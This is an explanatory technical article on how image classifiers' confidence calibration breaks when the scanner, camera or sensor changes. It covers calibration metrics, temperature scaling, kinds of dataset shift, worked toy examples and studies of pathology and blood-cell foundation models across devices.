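# Keeping a model's confidence calibrated when the scanner, camera or sensor changes

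## What calibration means and what changes with the equipment

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes and reports a *confidence*, which is the probability it gives to that class. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a network sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. At the hospital where its developers trained it, the network reports 95% confidence on a thousand images, and 950 of those answers are correct. At a second hospital, which has a scanner of another make, it again reports 95% confidence on a thousand images, but only 800 answers are correct. A radiologist who relies on the reported confidence would expect 50 errors in the second batch, but there are 200.

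The *source device* is the equipment that produced the data used to train and first calibrate a model. A *new device* is any equipment whose data the model processes later. It may come from another vendor, but it may also be a different product from the same vendor, a second unit of the same product, or the old scanner with new firmware.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classification network outputs one raw number per class, the *logit*. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

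$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest logit becomes the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2.94 gives a confidence of 95%, and a difference of 1.39 gives 80%. The formula does not ensure that these probabilities match observed frequencies. The pneumonia network would also produce two probabilities that add up to one if it were given a photograph of a cat.

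The tie to frequencies is a separate requirement. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. The probability on the left runs over the joint distribution of images and labels, so calibration is a property of a model together with a source of data. The same network, with not one weight altered, can be calibrated for one scanner and miscalibrated for another. There is also a stricter version, which Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set beside this one: it demands that the probabilities of all the classes match the observed frequencies, and not just the probability of the predicted class.

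Engineers also use "calibration" in a different sense. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it as an operation in two steps. The first relates the known values of measurement standards to the readings an instrument gives for them, with the uncertainties of both, and the second uses that relation to turn later readings into measurement results. A scanner can pass this *instrument calibration* while the classifier that reads its images remains badly overconfident. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023), however, standardising the scanners of four laboratories with a colour calibration slide consistently improved the confidence calibration of a prostate cancer model run on 1,161 slide images.

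### Measuring the gap

The most common summary figure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort $n$ predictions into $M$ groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence, take the mean confidence and the accuracy in each group, and average the absolute differences, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

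At the second hospital, all thousand predictions fall into one group, and the ECE is $|0.80-0.95|=0.15$. ECE measures only how well confidence matches accuracy. If half the patients have pneumonia, a model that answers 50% for everyone has an ECE of zero but is useless for telling who has it. ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), and estimates from few cases are biased.

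Two other measures need no groups. Write $\hat p_{ik}$ for the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on image $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. The *Brier score* is the mean squared distance between the two, and the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) looks only at the probability given to the true class $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2\qquad\qquad \mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat p_{i,y_i}$$

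Lower is better for both. Statisticians call them strictly proper, which means that in expectation only the true probabilities achieve the best score. They reward calibration and the ability to tell the classes apart in a single number, and that makes them harder to read than ECE. Worked out for the two hospitals, with natural logarithms:

| Thousand images | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | NLL |
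|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source device | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.095 | 0.199 |
| New device | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.365 | 0.640 |
| New device, confidence corrected | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.320 | 0.500 |

The Brier score rises by 0.27 on the new device, and correcting the confidence removes only 0.045 of that increase. The rest comes from lost accuracy, which adjusting the confidence cannot restore. It is impossible to tell from the two Brier scores alone how much of the increase is due to miscalibration.

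NLL penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. An image whose true class received a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the NLL sum, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, whereas a single image can add at most 2 to the Brier sum. A handful of such images can therefore dominate the NLL of a small test set. Brier scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because many medical authors, including Van Calster and colleagues, compute the score for a two-class problem from the probability of disease alone, which gives exactly half the value of the formula above.

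A *reliability diagram* plots each group used to compute the ECE, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence (the second hospital's has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80), and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so a histogram of the confidences belongs next to it. A point far from the diagonal at 55% confidence may represent only six images. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) explains that with two classes the left half stays empty because the predicted class always has a probability of at least one half. Medical papers often plot the probability of disease instead, from 0 to 1, and a point below the diagonal then means that the model overestimates the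 risk. Van Calster and colleagues prefer such a plot, with confidence intervals, to any summary statistic, since a model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another.

Most medical imaging papers lead with the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which does not measure calibration. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but no patient would come near the 10% at which guidance often recommends the more extensive operation. The miscalibration was milder in their real data on 894 women, where the model reached an AUC of 0.91 but 23% more of the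 tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. A stable AUC on a new scanner therefore suggests that the model still ranks cases as well as before, but its probabilities may no longer be calibrated.

The standard correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

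A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it, so temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence. It cannot change the predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, and it cannot correct a model that is overconfident on one kind of image and underconfident on another.

In the two-hospital example, $T=2.12$ turns 95% into 80%. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising the NLL on labelled cases held out from training. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also found that most networks of the time had an ECE of between 4% and 10% before correction, even with no change of equipment. Minderer and colleagues later found that several newer architectures were much better calibrated before correction. Some of the error on a new device may therefore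 have been there already, and only a measurement on the source device can show how much. The results of Guo and colleagues also depend on their stated assumption that the held-out cases and the test cases come from the same distribution, which no longer holds when the equipment changes.

### The recording chain

The classifier receives an image produced by a chain of physical and computational steps, and a change to any step changes the pixel values.

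In a camera, light first passes through a lens, which softens fine detail, darkens the corners and bends straight lines by amounts that vary from lens to lens. The sensor collects the light through a mosaic of colour filters, so each pixel records only one colour. Its readings are noisy, partly because of the randomness of light itself and partly because of the electronics. The filter dyes differ between sensor designs, so two cameras record different colour values for the same object under the same lamp. A processor in the camera then estimates the missing colours at each pixel, sets the white balance, reduces noise, sharpens edges and narrows the brightness range to suit a screen. Phones often merge several exposures as well. Finally, compression (usually JPEG) discards fine detail and can leave faint block patterns. A scanner for pathology slides works similarly, with a lamp and a microscope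 objective in front of the sensor.

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body, and the tube voltage and the metal filters in front of the tube determine the energies in the beam. Detectors measure what comes out at many angles, and software computes an image from these measurements, a step called reconstruction. For this step, the operator or the vendor chooses a kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. Newer reconstruction methods also alter the texture of the noise, in ways that a radiologist may hardly notice. CT values have a physical scale anchored to water and air, but ordinary magnetic resonance images have no such scale. Their grey values depend on the strength of the magnet, the receiving coils, the timing of the pulses and the vendor's scaling, so the same tissue can have quite different values on two machines.

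Almost every part of the imaging chain can differ between vendors, and the processing software is usually proprietary, so a buyer cannot inspect it. Two units of the same model share a design but differ in small manufacturing variations, such as pixel sensitivity or optical alignment, and in the settings each site has chosen. Over time, lamps and X-ray tubes age, detector elements fail and technicians replace parts. These changes are mostly gradual or local, but a firmware update can abruptly alter the processing on every unit that receives it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists software updates among the recurrent causes of shifts that affect medical imaging systems. *RadEdit* (2023), which uses edited images to test medical image models, notes that patient positioning and the markings on the image also vary with scanner and protocol.

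### Acquisition, covariate and prevalence shift

New equipment often comes with different patients and different disease rates, and each of these changes affects the model's confidence differently. To separate these effects, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add the true anatomy $Z$, which nobody observes directly, as a third variable alongside the image $X$ and the label $Y$. They treat the image as an imperfect measurement of $Z$ that depends on the device.

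*Acquisition shift* is a change in that measurement, $P(X\mid Z)$, so the same breast or lung yields a different image. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to grade breast density on ordinary images from one mammography scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested them on images from five other scanners. A sixth test set consisted of "C-view" images from the Selenia Dimensions itself, so acquisition shift can occur without a change of scanner.

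*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. A chest clinic that begins to see more women is an example, provided that a given X-ray is still as likely to mean pneumonia as before. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reproduces such a change by varying the share of women in a test set of chest X-rays. Castro and colleagues, who call roughly this case population shift, note that a predictor learned on the old population in principle remains valid on the new one. However, the training data must have covered the kinds of image that now appear, and a model that is too simple may still predict poorly.

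*Prevalence shift*, or label shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, $P(Y)$, while the images within each class look the same. Bayes' rule gives its exact effect on confidence. Suppose that half the patients at the source hospital have pneumonia and that a calibrated model gives an image a 95% probability of it. If the model moves to a clinic where 17% of patients have pneumonia and the scanner stays the same, the correct probability for that image is 80%. The gap between the two hospitals at the start of this section could therefore arise without any change of equipment, at least for images the model labels as pneumonia. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) treats recalibration as necessary whenever prevalence changes.

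Authors disagree on where a change of scanner belongs in this scheme. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, names different acquisition devices as a common cause of covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes them under conditional shift, a change in how each class looks, $P(X\mid Y)$. The distinction matters because methods for covariate shift assume that $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed. If a new mammography unit renders fatty tissue at the grey level that the source device gave to dense tissue, the same pixels now have a different label, and the assumption is false. Treating acquisition shift as a separate category, as Castro and colleagues do, avoids that assumption.

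A move to a new site usually combines all three changes. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on research images from a 3-tesla magnetic resonance scanner, mostly of older patients, and then used routinely on 1.5-tesla machines, where the image quality, patient ages and mix of tumour types are all different. Of the four medical datasets in the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, the chest X-ray and retina sets combine changes in scanner, prevalence and population. The retina images come from the United States, France and India, on equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phones. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) reports a similar mix of changes in dermatology, between consumer cameras in American clinics and a teledermatology service in Australia and New Zealand.

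New equipment can change the labels too. When a more sensitive diagnostic tool comes into use, doctors assign some patients to a different stage of disease even though their health has not changed. Oncologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. A drop in calibration at a new site may therefore come from the labels rather than the scanner. The cleanest way to isolate the device's effect is to use *paired scans*, in which several devices record the same specimen or scene, and judge them all against one set of labels.

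## How a new device makes confidence scores wrong

A model that uses a single number from each image is enough to show how a new device breaks calibration. Suppose the pneumonia model reduces a chest X-ray to one *feature* $x$, say the cloudiness of the lungs, and half the patients have pneumonia ($Y=1$). On the source device, $x$ has a normal distribution with variance 1 in each group, with a mean of +1 among the sick and −1 among the healthy. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of pneumonia:

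$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\log\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}=2x$$

The calibrated probability is therefore $\sigma(2x)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, the two-class form of softmax. A patient with $x=1$ gets a probability of 0.88. Predicting pneumonia whenever $x>0$ is correct for 84% of patients, and the AUC is 0.92.

### Offset, scale and noise

Now the hospital replaces the scanner. The patients, the disease rate and the model stay the same, so the model still computes $\sigma(2x')$ from the new scanner's reading $x'$.

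If the new scanner adds 1 to every reading, a patient who reads 1 would have read 0 on the old one, halfway between the two groups. The model gives this patient a 0.88 probability of pneumonia, but the true probability is 0.50. The healthy group is now centred on the decision threshold, so the model classifies half of them as sick, and accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.74. The AUC stays at 0.92 because adding the same number to every reading doesn't change their order. The model is overconfident when it predicts pneumonia and underconfident when it doesn't. At a reading of −0.5, for example, it predicts "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.73, but the correct confidence is 0.95.

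A scanner may instead multiply every reading by a factor $g$. A reading of $x'$ then corresponds to an old reading of $x'/g$, and the true probability is $\sigma(2x'/g)$. At a reading of 1, the model outputs 0.88. If $g=2$, the true probability at that reading is 0.73, and the model is overconfident on every patient. If $g=0.5$, it is 0.98, and the model is underconfident on every patient. Accuracy and AUC do not change in either case.

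If the new scanner adds independent random noise with variance 1, each group keeps its mean but now has a variance of 2, and the true probability becomes $\sigma(x')$. The correct confidence for a reading of 1 is again 0.73, but this time accuracy falls to 0.76 and the AUC to 0.84 because the noise destroys information.

| New device | True probability at a reading of 1 (model: 0.88) | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Exact correction |
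|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0 | none needed |
| Adds 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.12 | subtract 2 from the log-odds |
| Multiplies by 2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 | temperature 2 |
| Multiplies by 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.11 | temperature 0.5 |
| Adds noise of variance 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.10 | temperature 2 |

The ECE for the offset understates the damage, because it pools positive and negative answers of equal confidence, and their errors partly cancel.

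Temperature scaling exactly corrects the change of scale and the added noise, but not the offset. At a reading of 1 the true probability is 0.50, but $\sigma(2/T)$ stays above 0.50 for every positive temperature $T$. Correcting the offset requires a *bias term*, a fixed number added to the log-odds. A bias of $-2$ gives $\sigma(2x'-2)$, which is the true probability. It also moves the decision threshold to 1, which returns accuracy to 0.84.

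A real device can do all of this at once. If it adds $a$, multiplies by $g$ and adds noise of variance $s^2$, the same calculation gives

$$P(Y=1\mid x')=\sigma\!\left(\frac{2g\,(x'-a)}{g^2+s^2}\right)$$

so one slope and one bias term are enough to restore calibration. The formula also allows changes to cancel. A scanner that halves every reading and adds noise of variance 0.25 leaves the model perfectly calibrated, although the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.84. A drop in AUC on a new device is therefore no proof that calibration has broken.

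Statisticians have studied the same problem for risk models built on measurements such as blood pressure or body weight. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated logistic regression models whose inputs came from one measurement procedure during development and another during validation. They report the *calibration slope*, which comes from regressing the outcomes on the model's log-odds. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and if there is no offset, the matching temperature is one divided by the slope. In their model with a single input, a less precise instrument at validation lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.66 on average, with a median slope of 0.38. A more precise instrument raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.75, with a median slope of 3.1. A more precise instrument can therefore improve the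 ranking of patients while making the probabilities underconfident. A constant measurement offset made the models overestimate risk but did not change the AUC. The damage was smaller in models with a second input that was measured the same way in both settings.

The effect also appears in real clinical models. *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance* reports that changing the measurement procedure moved the AUC by at most 0.08 in either direction, while the calibration slope ranged from 0.50 to 1.67 and the intercept, the counterpart of the bias term, from −0.70 to 1.43. With an intercept of 1.43, a reported probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 81%.

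The corrections in the table are exact only if the device affects both classes in the same way. A CT reconstruction that smooths away small nodules but hardly alters healthy lung violates this condition. Luijken and colleagues simulated a case where the readings became noisier only for patients with the disease, and the median slope fell to 0.55. When the variances of the two groups differ, the true log-odds are no longer a linear function of the reading, so no slope and bias term can match them everywhere.

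### The same reading with a different meaning

On the old scanner, a reading of 1 meant an 88% probability of pneumonia. On the new ones it means 50%, 73% or 98%. The patients are the same, but $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, so covariate shift does not hold for the measured feature. Scanner changes are nevertheless commonly treated as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* lists scanner differences among the causes of both covariate shift and conditional shift, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* counts acquisition shift as a subcategory of covariate shift because a changed measurement affects the input. Each of the four changes in the table affects the input and also alters the label probability at a given reading.

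The relation between the label and the anatomy stays fixed when the device changes. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) base their definition of *measurement shift* on this in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. They assume that each device maps an underlying scene to the image the network receives. If the early layers could learn to extract the same features from the new image as they did from the old one, the final layer would work again unchanged. An offset or a change of scale fits this description, because you can subtract the offset or divide by the scale factor. Noise fits it only partly, because no function of the noisy reading recovers the old one.

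Eastwood and colleagues exclude cases in which the network relied on shortcuts that the new data do not contain. For example, a network might partly recognise pneumonia by a mark that one hospital's portable scanner prints on its images. If a new scanner didn't print the mark, that feature could not be restored, and the network would have to learn new ones.

### Embeddings that reveal the device

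A deep network computes hundreds of features. Its last layer takes an *embedding* $h$, the list of numbers by which the network represents the image, and computes each logit as $z_k=w_k\cdot h+b_k$, with a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class. If a new device adds the same vector $d$ to every embedding, the log-odds between classes $j$ and $k$ change by

$$(w_j-w_k)\cdot d$$

This is the offset from the one-dimensional example. Its effect on the confidence depends on its direction. Only the part of the shift along $w_j-w_k$ changes the odds between the two classes, so a small shift in that direction can change the predicted class even though a large one at right angles leaves those odds the same.

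Embeddings carry strong traces of how an image was produced. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested pretrained networks on images of white blood cells from four public collections. For 11 of the networks, they trained a linear classifier to identify an image's collection from its embedding alone. They used 79 images of each of five cell types from each collection, so that differences in the mix of cells could not reveal the collection. The mean accuracy was 0.997, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Linear classifiers trained to identify the cell type from the same embeddings reached only 0.891. Even within a single cell type, the collection could be identified with a mean accuracy of 0.990. The collections differ in laboratory, stain and preparation as well as in microscope and camera, so these results cannot be attributed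 to the imaging equipment alone.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to isolating the scanner's effect. They examined lymph-node images from five Dutch medical centres, using embeddings from Phikon-v2, a network pretrained on pathology slides. They grouped the embeddings automatically and compared the groups with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The index was 0.46 for medical centre and 0.00 for the presence of tumour. Images from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud, while images from each of the other two centres, which used other scanners, formed a separate cloud. Images from three different laboratories would be unlikely to overlap like this if staining were the main cause of the separation. For the other two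 centres, however, both the scanner and the laboratory differed, so either could explain why their images were separate.

Assuming covariate shift helps even less when the embeddings from two devices hardly overlap. The labelled cases from the source device contain no information about the label probabilities for the other device's embeddings, so the model has to extrapolate. Covariate shift still holds formally, because one can always define a single $P(Y\mid h)$ that covers both sets of embeddings.

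A detectable trace of the device is a poor guide to how much harm the device does. Across the networks that Sharma and Tapadiva tested, how accurately a classifier could identify the collection had almost no relation to the loss of performance on new collections (a rank correlation of −0.09). The main directions that separated the collections contained only 3% to 16% of the variation that separated the cell types, and this share did not predict the loss either. The formula above makes these results less surprising, because the damage depends on how far the shift runs along the directions the classifier uses. If the shift is very large, even a small share of it along those directions can be enough to cause damage.

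Some of the shift lies along directions that separate the collections. When Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions that best separated them and retrained the classifiers, macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every cell type equal weight, rose by 0.063 on new collections, and performance on the source collection did not fall. The gain ranged from 0.145 for one general-purpose network to almost nothing for BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and their captions.

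### A shift of the averages

Sharma and Tapadiva identify a shift in the mean of each feature as the main effect they could measure. This is the same kind of offset, but in many dimensions, and it helps explain why a temperature fitted on the source device is of little use. The classifiers were almost perfectly calibrated on that device, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and barely changed the scores.

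They also tested the most obvious physical cause by artificially altering the stain and colour of source images, but this did not reproduce the failure. DinoBloom, a network pretrained on blood cells, was insensitive to the artificial changes but did badly on real images from MLL23, a collection recorded in Munich with a different microscope system. One version correctly classified only 16% of the lymphocytes in MLL23 and misclassified 57% as neutrophils. DINOv2, a general-purpose network, still correctly classified 82% of the lymphocytes. A laboratory that tests a model only by altering the stain and colour of its own images may therefore be falsely reassured.

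The shift in the means also doesn't fully explain the miscalibration. Re-centring and rescaling the features on the new collections lowered the average ECE only from 0.35 to 0.29. This is weak evidence against the mechanism, because the procedure estimated the means using cell types guessed by the failing classifier. A temperature fitted with the true labels of the new collection did much better but still left an ECE of 0.07. If the new equipment had only changed the scale of the logits or added uniform noise, as in the simple example, that temperature should have removed nearly all of the error.

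Removing traces of the device from a model's embeddings does not guarantee good calibration. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology networks to suppress these traces, and all ten networks' embeddings then depended less on the medical centre. On a general benchmark of pathology tasks, calibration improved for five networks and worsened slightly for the other five.

### The length of the embedding

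An older line of work looks for the cause in the last layer. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, leave out the bias and write each logit as a product of two lengths and an angle:

$$z_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\phi_k$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of class $k$. The angles largely determine which class the model predicts. The length $\lVert h\rVert$ scales all the logits equally, so it acts as an inverse temperature. If two classes have weight vectors of length 1 and cosines of 0.8 and 0.5, an embedding of length 10 gives a logit difference of 3 and a confidence of 95%. An embedding of length 5 at the same angles gives a confidence of 82%.

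Once a network classifies most of its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by lengthening their embeddings. Tian and colleagues argue that it therefore learns to produce long embeddings for nearly every image. On degraded images, the angles separate the classes less well and accuracy falls, but the embeddings stay long, which keeps confidence high.

Tian and colleagues' evidence comes from CIFAR-100 photographs with artificial noise and blur. During training, the angles of clean and noisy images drifted apart while the lengths stayed close together. The ECE on noisy images rose fastest while the length was growing and the angles were changing little. Across four networks and three kinds of corruption, length and ECE correlated positively during training. This is weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. They got better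 evidence by changing the last layer so that the length responded more to the input, and adjusting it on clean validation images. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the ECE of one network fell from 0.24 to 0.08 at about the same accuracy.

A large enough change affects even the embedding length of an unmodified network, which in the same work separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUC of 0.90. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated images or added noise in growing amounts and found that the signal in the later layers shrank as the images became less like the training data. Their explanation is that the weights of a trained layer respond mainly to a few directions, and less of the signal lies along those directions as images become less familiar. The output then comes mostly from the biases, and the prediction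 drifts towards a constant, which for a classifier is close to the class frequencies in the training data. They observed this drift on eight datasets, with different architectures and loss functions.

The two accounts are compatible if confidence falls on unfamiliar images but accuracy falls sooner. Radiologists can usually read images from a replacement scanner without difficulty, so those images would fall in the range where the angles have changed but the length has not yet shrunk much. This reading is plausible, but neither set of experiments tested it on a change of scanner.

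A network whose output drifts towards the class frequencies can still report high confidence. With ten equally common classes, it would drift towards a confidence of 10%, but in a screening programme where 1% of the training images show disease, it would drift towards a 99% probability of "healthy". A network that had stopped responding to the image would then look sure of a negative finding. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes the related point that, for networks in general, a plausible constant may be more dangerous than an output that is visibly out of range, because it arouses less suspicion. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift, such as images altered deliberately to fool the network, and they write that they cannot yet characterise when the drift will occur.

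*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that shifts mainly alter fine patterns such as texture and sharp edges, which networks use as shortcuts to reach overly confident predictions. Sharpening, compression and CT reconstruction kernels do change fine detail, so the explanation fits many changes of equipment. It fits less well for a different white balance or the arbitrary grey scale of another magnetic resonance scanner, which change broad areas of the image as much as its texture.

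These explanations do not yet let anyone predict, without labelled cases from the new device, which network will stay calibrated on it or how large the error will be. Sharma and Tapadiva suspect that the differences come from the size of the shift and the arrangement of the classes in each network's embedding, but they did not isolate the effect of either. In theory, even the direction of the error is uncertain, because a cleaner instrument should make a network underconfident. Settling these points would require scanning the same specimens on both devices and measuring the confidence, the embedding length and the change in features.

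## How far calibration has been found to drift between devices

The clearest evidence comes from paired scans. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues took 384 breast tumour slides from a Stockholm hospital, one per patient, and scanned each on five machines: a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40, a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and two Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XRs. The Ocus20 magnifies 20 times and the others 40 times, so the researchers resampled all the images to the same resolution.

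The researchers tested 14 pretrained networks. Thirteen were *pathology foundation models*, large networks that developers train on huge numbers of tissue images so that others can reuse the embeddings. The other was trained on ordinary photographs. They left each network's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on its embeddings, using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from more than 40 sites. Three of the five tasks were to predict whether a tumour tests positive for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor or HER2, all routine markers in breast cancer. The other two were to predict the tumour's grade, one using two grades and the other three. They did not train on the Stockholm slides, so the study compares five test scanners with one another rather than a source device with a new one.

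The AUC was largely similar on all five scanners, although most networks did consistently worse at tumour grading on the Ocus20. The probabilities were less stable. For every pair of scanners, Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on the other and drew a smoothed curve through the points. For most pairs, the curve deviated from the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, by an amount that depended on the network. The exception was the pair of Hamamatsu scanners, on which each slide got nearly the same probability.

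A small invented example shows how decisions can change while the AUC holds. Suppose that a model's log-odds for a positive marker are 1 lower on scanner B than on scanner A for every slide:

| Slide | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on scanner A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Probability on scanner B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The model ranks the slides in the same order on both scanners, so the AUC is identical. At a threshold of 0.5, however, three slides are positive on scanner A and only one on scanner B. To get the same decisions on both, the laboratory would have to lower the threshold for scanner B to 0.27.

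Thiringer and colleagues measured such disagreements with Fleiss' kappa, which treats the five scanners as five raters of the same slides:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of scanner pairs for which the model gives a slide the same class, averaged over all slides. $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the model predicts each class. In the example, the predictions from the two scanners match on three of five slides, so $P_o=0.6$. Four of the ten predictions are positive, so $P_e=0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$, and kappa is only 0.17.

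In the real data, kappa ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor. With two classes, a kappa of 0.85 means that predictions differ between two scanners on at most 7.5% of slides on average. A kappa of 0.4 for HER2 is harder to interpret because only 8.8% of the Stockholm tumours were HER2-positive. If the model predicted "positive" for about that share, its predictions would differ between two scanners on about 10% of slides, more than the share that are positive. High agreement also doesn't mean that the predictions are correct. The network trained on photographs had a fairly high kappa for HER2 but a low AUC, probably because it nearly always predicted "negative".

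### What disagreement between scanners proves

This comparison of probabilities between scanners does not use the labels, so it cannot give an ECE, but it can reveal miscalibration. If a model is calibrated, its average predicted probability of a positive marker equals the share of tumours that are positive. That share is the same on every scanner because the slides are the same, so a model whose average probability differs between two scanners must be miscalibrated on at least one of them.

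A curve that leaves the diagonal is weaker evidence that calibration differs between scanners. If each scanner introduces its own random error, slides with a very high probability on one scanner will tend to have a somewhat lower one on the other through regression to the mean, even if the model is calibrated on both. The close match between the two Hamamatsu units makes random error between scans an unlikely explanation, but a scanner that records less detail could still produce some of the effect.

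Networks with stable embeddings did not always have stable probabilities. H0-mini is a small network trained to imitate a larger one while being less sensitive to changes in the images. Across scanners, it preserved the similarities between slides well, and its predicted classes agreed more often than those of the larger network, but its probabilities shifted markedly between some scanners. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which had also learned from image captions, were somewhat more stable on all these measures but were not among the best at the prediction tasks. Thiringer and colleagues suspect that the variety of the training images matters more than the captions, though their experiment cannot separate the two. Larger and newer networks were not reliably more stable.

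Replacing a scanner with another unit of the same model was the mildest change in the study, and it had little effect on most networks. Virchow, however, produced slightly different embeddings for images from the two Hamamatsu units. All the slides came from one hospital and one type of tissue, so the size of these shifts may differ for other organs or stains.

### Blood cells from four collections

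A study that compares separate collections can measure the full drop in calibration from a source device to new ones, but can no longer attribute the drop to the device alone. Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of 15 networks to recognise five types of white blood cell. Their source collection contained 10,298 images recorded by an automated system, the CellaVision DM96. They trained on 70% of these images, tested on the other 30%, then applied the same classifiers to three other public collections.

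The next table gives averages over the 15 networks. For comparison, the last row shows how a model would score if it ignored the image and gave each of the five cell types a probability of 20%.

| Test images | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source collection | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.03 |
| Three new collections | 0.348 | 0.783 | 3.20 |
| New, with the temperature fitted on the source | 0.315 | 0.750 | 2.52 |
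| New, with a temperature fitted on their true labels | 0.070 | 0.597 | 1.21 |
| 20% for every cell type | depends on the cell mix | 0.800 | 1.61 |

On the new collections, the Brier score was hardly better than that of a model that ignores the image, and the NLL was twice as high. The networks' scores still helped to tell the cell types apart, since fitting a temperature on the true labels brought the NLL below 1.61, the value for a model that ignores the image. Very confident errors caused most of the increase in NLL. A temperature fitted on the source data barely helped, but a few dozen labelled images from each new collection gave most of the possible improvement.

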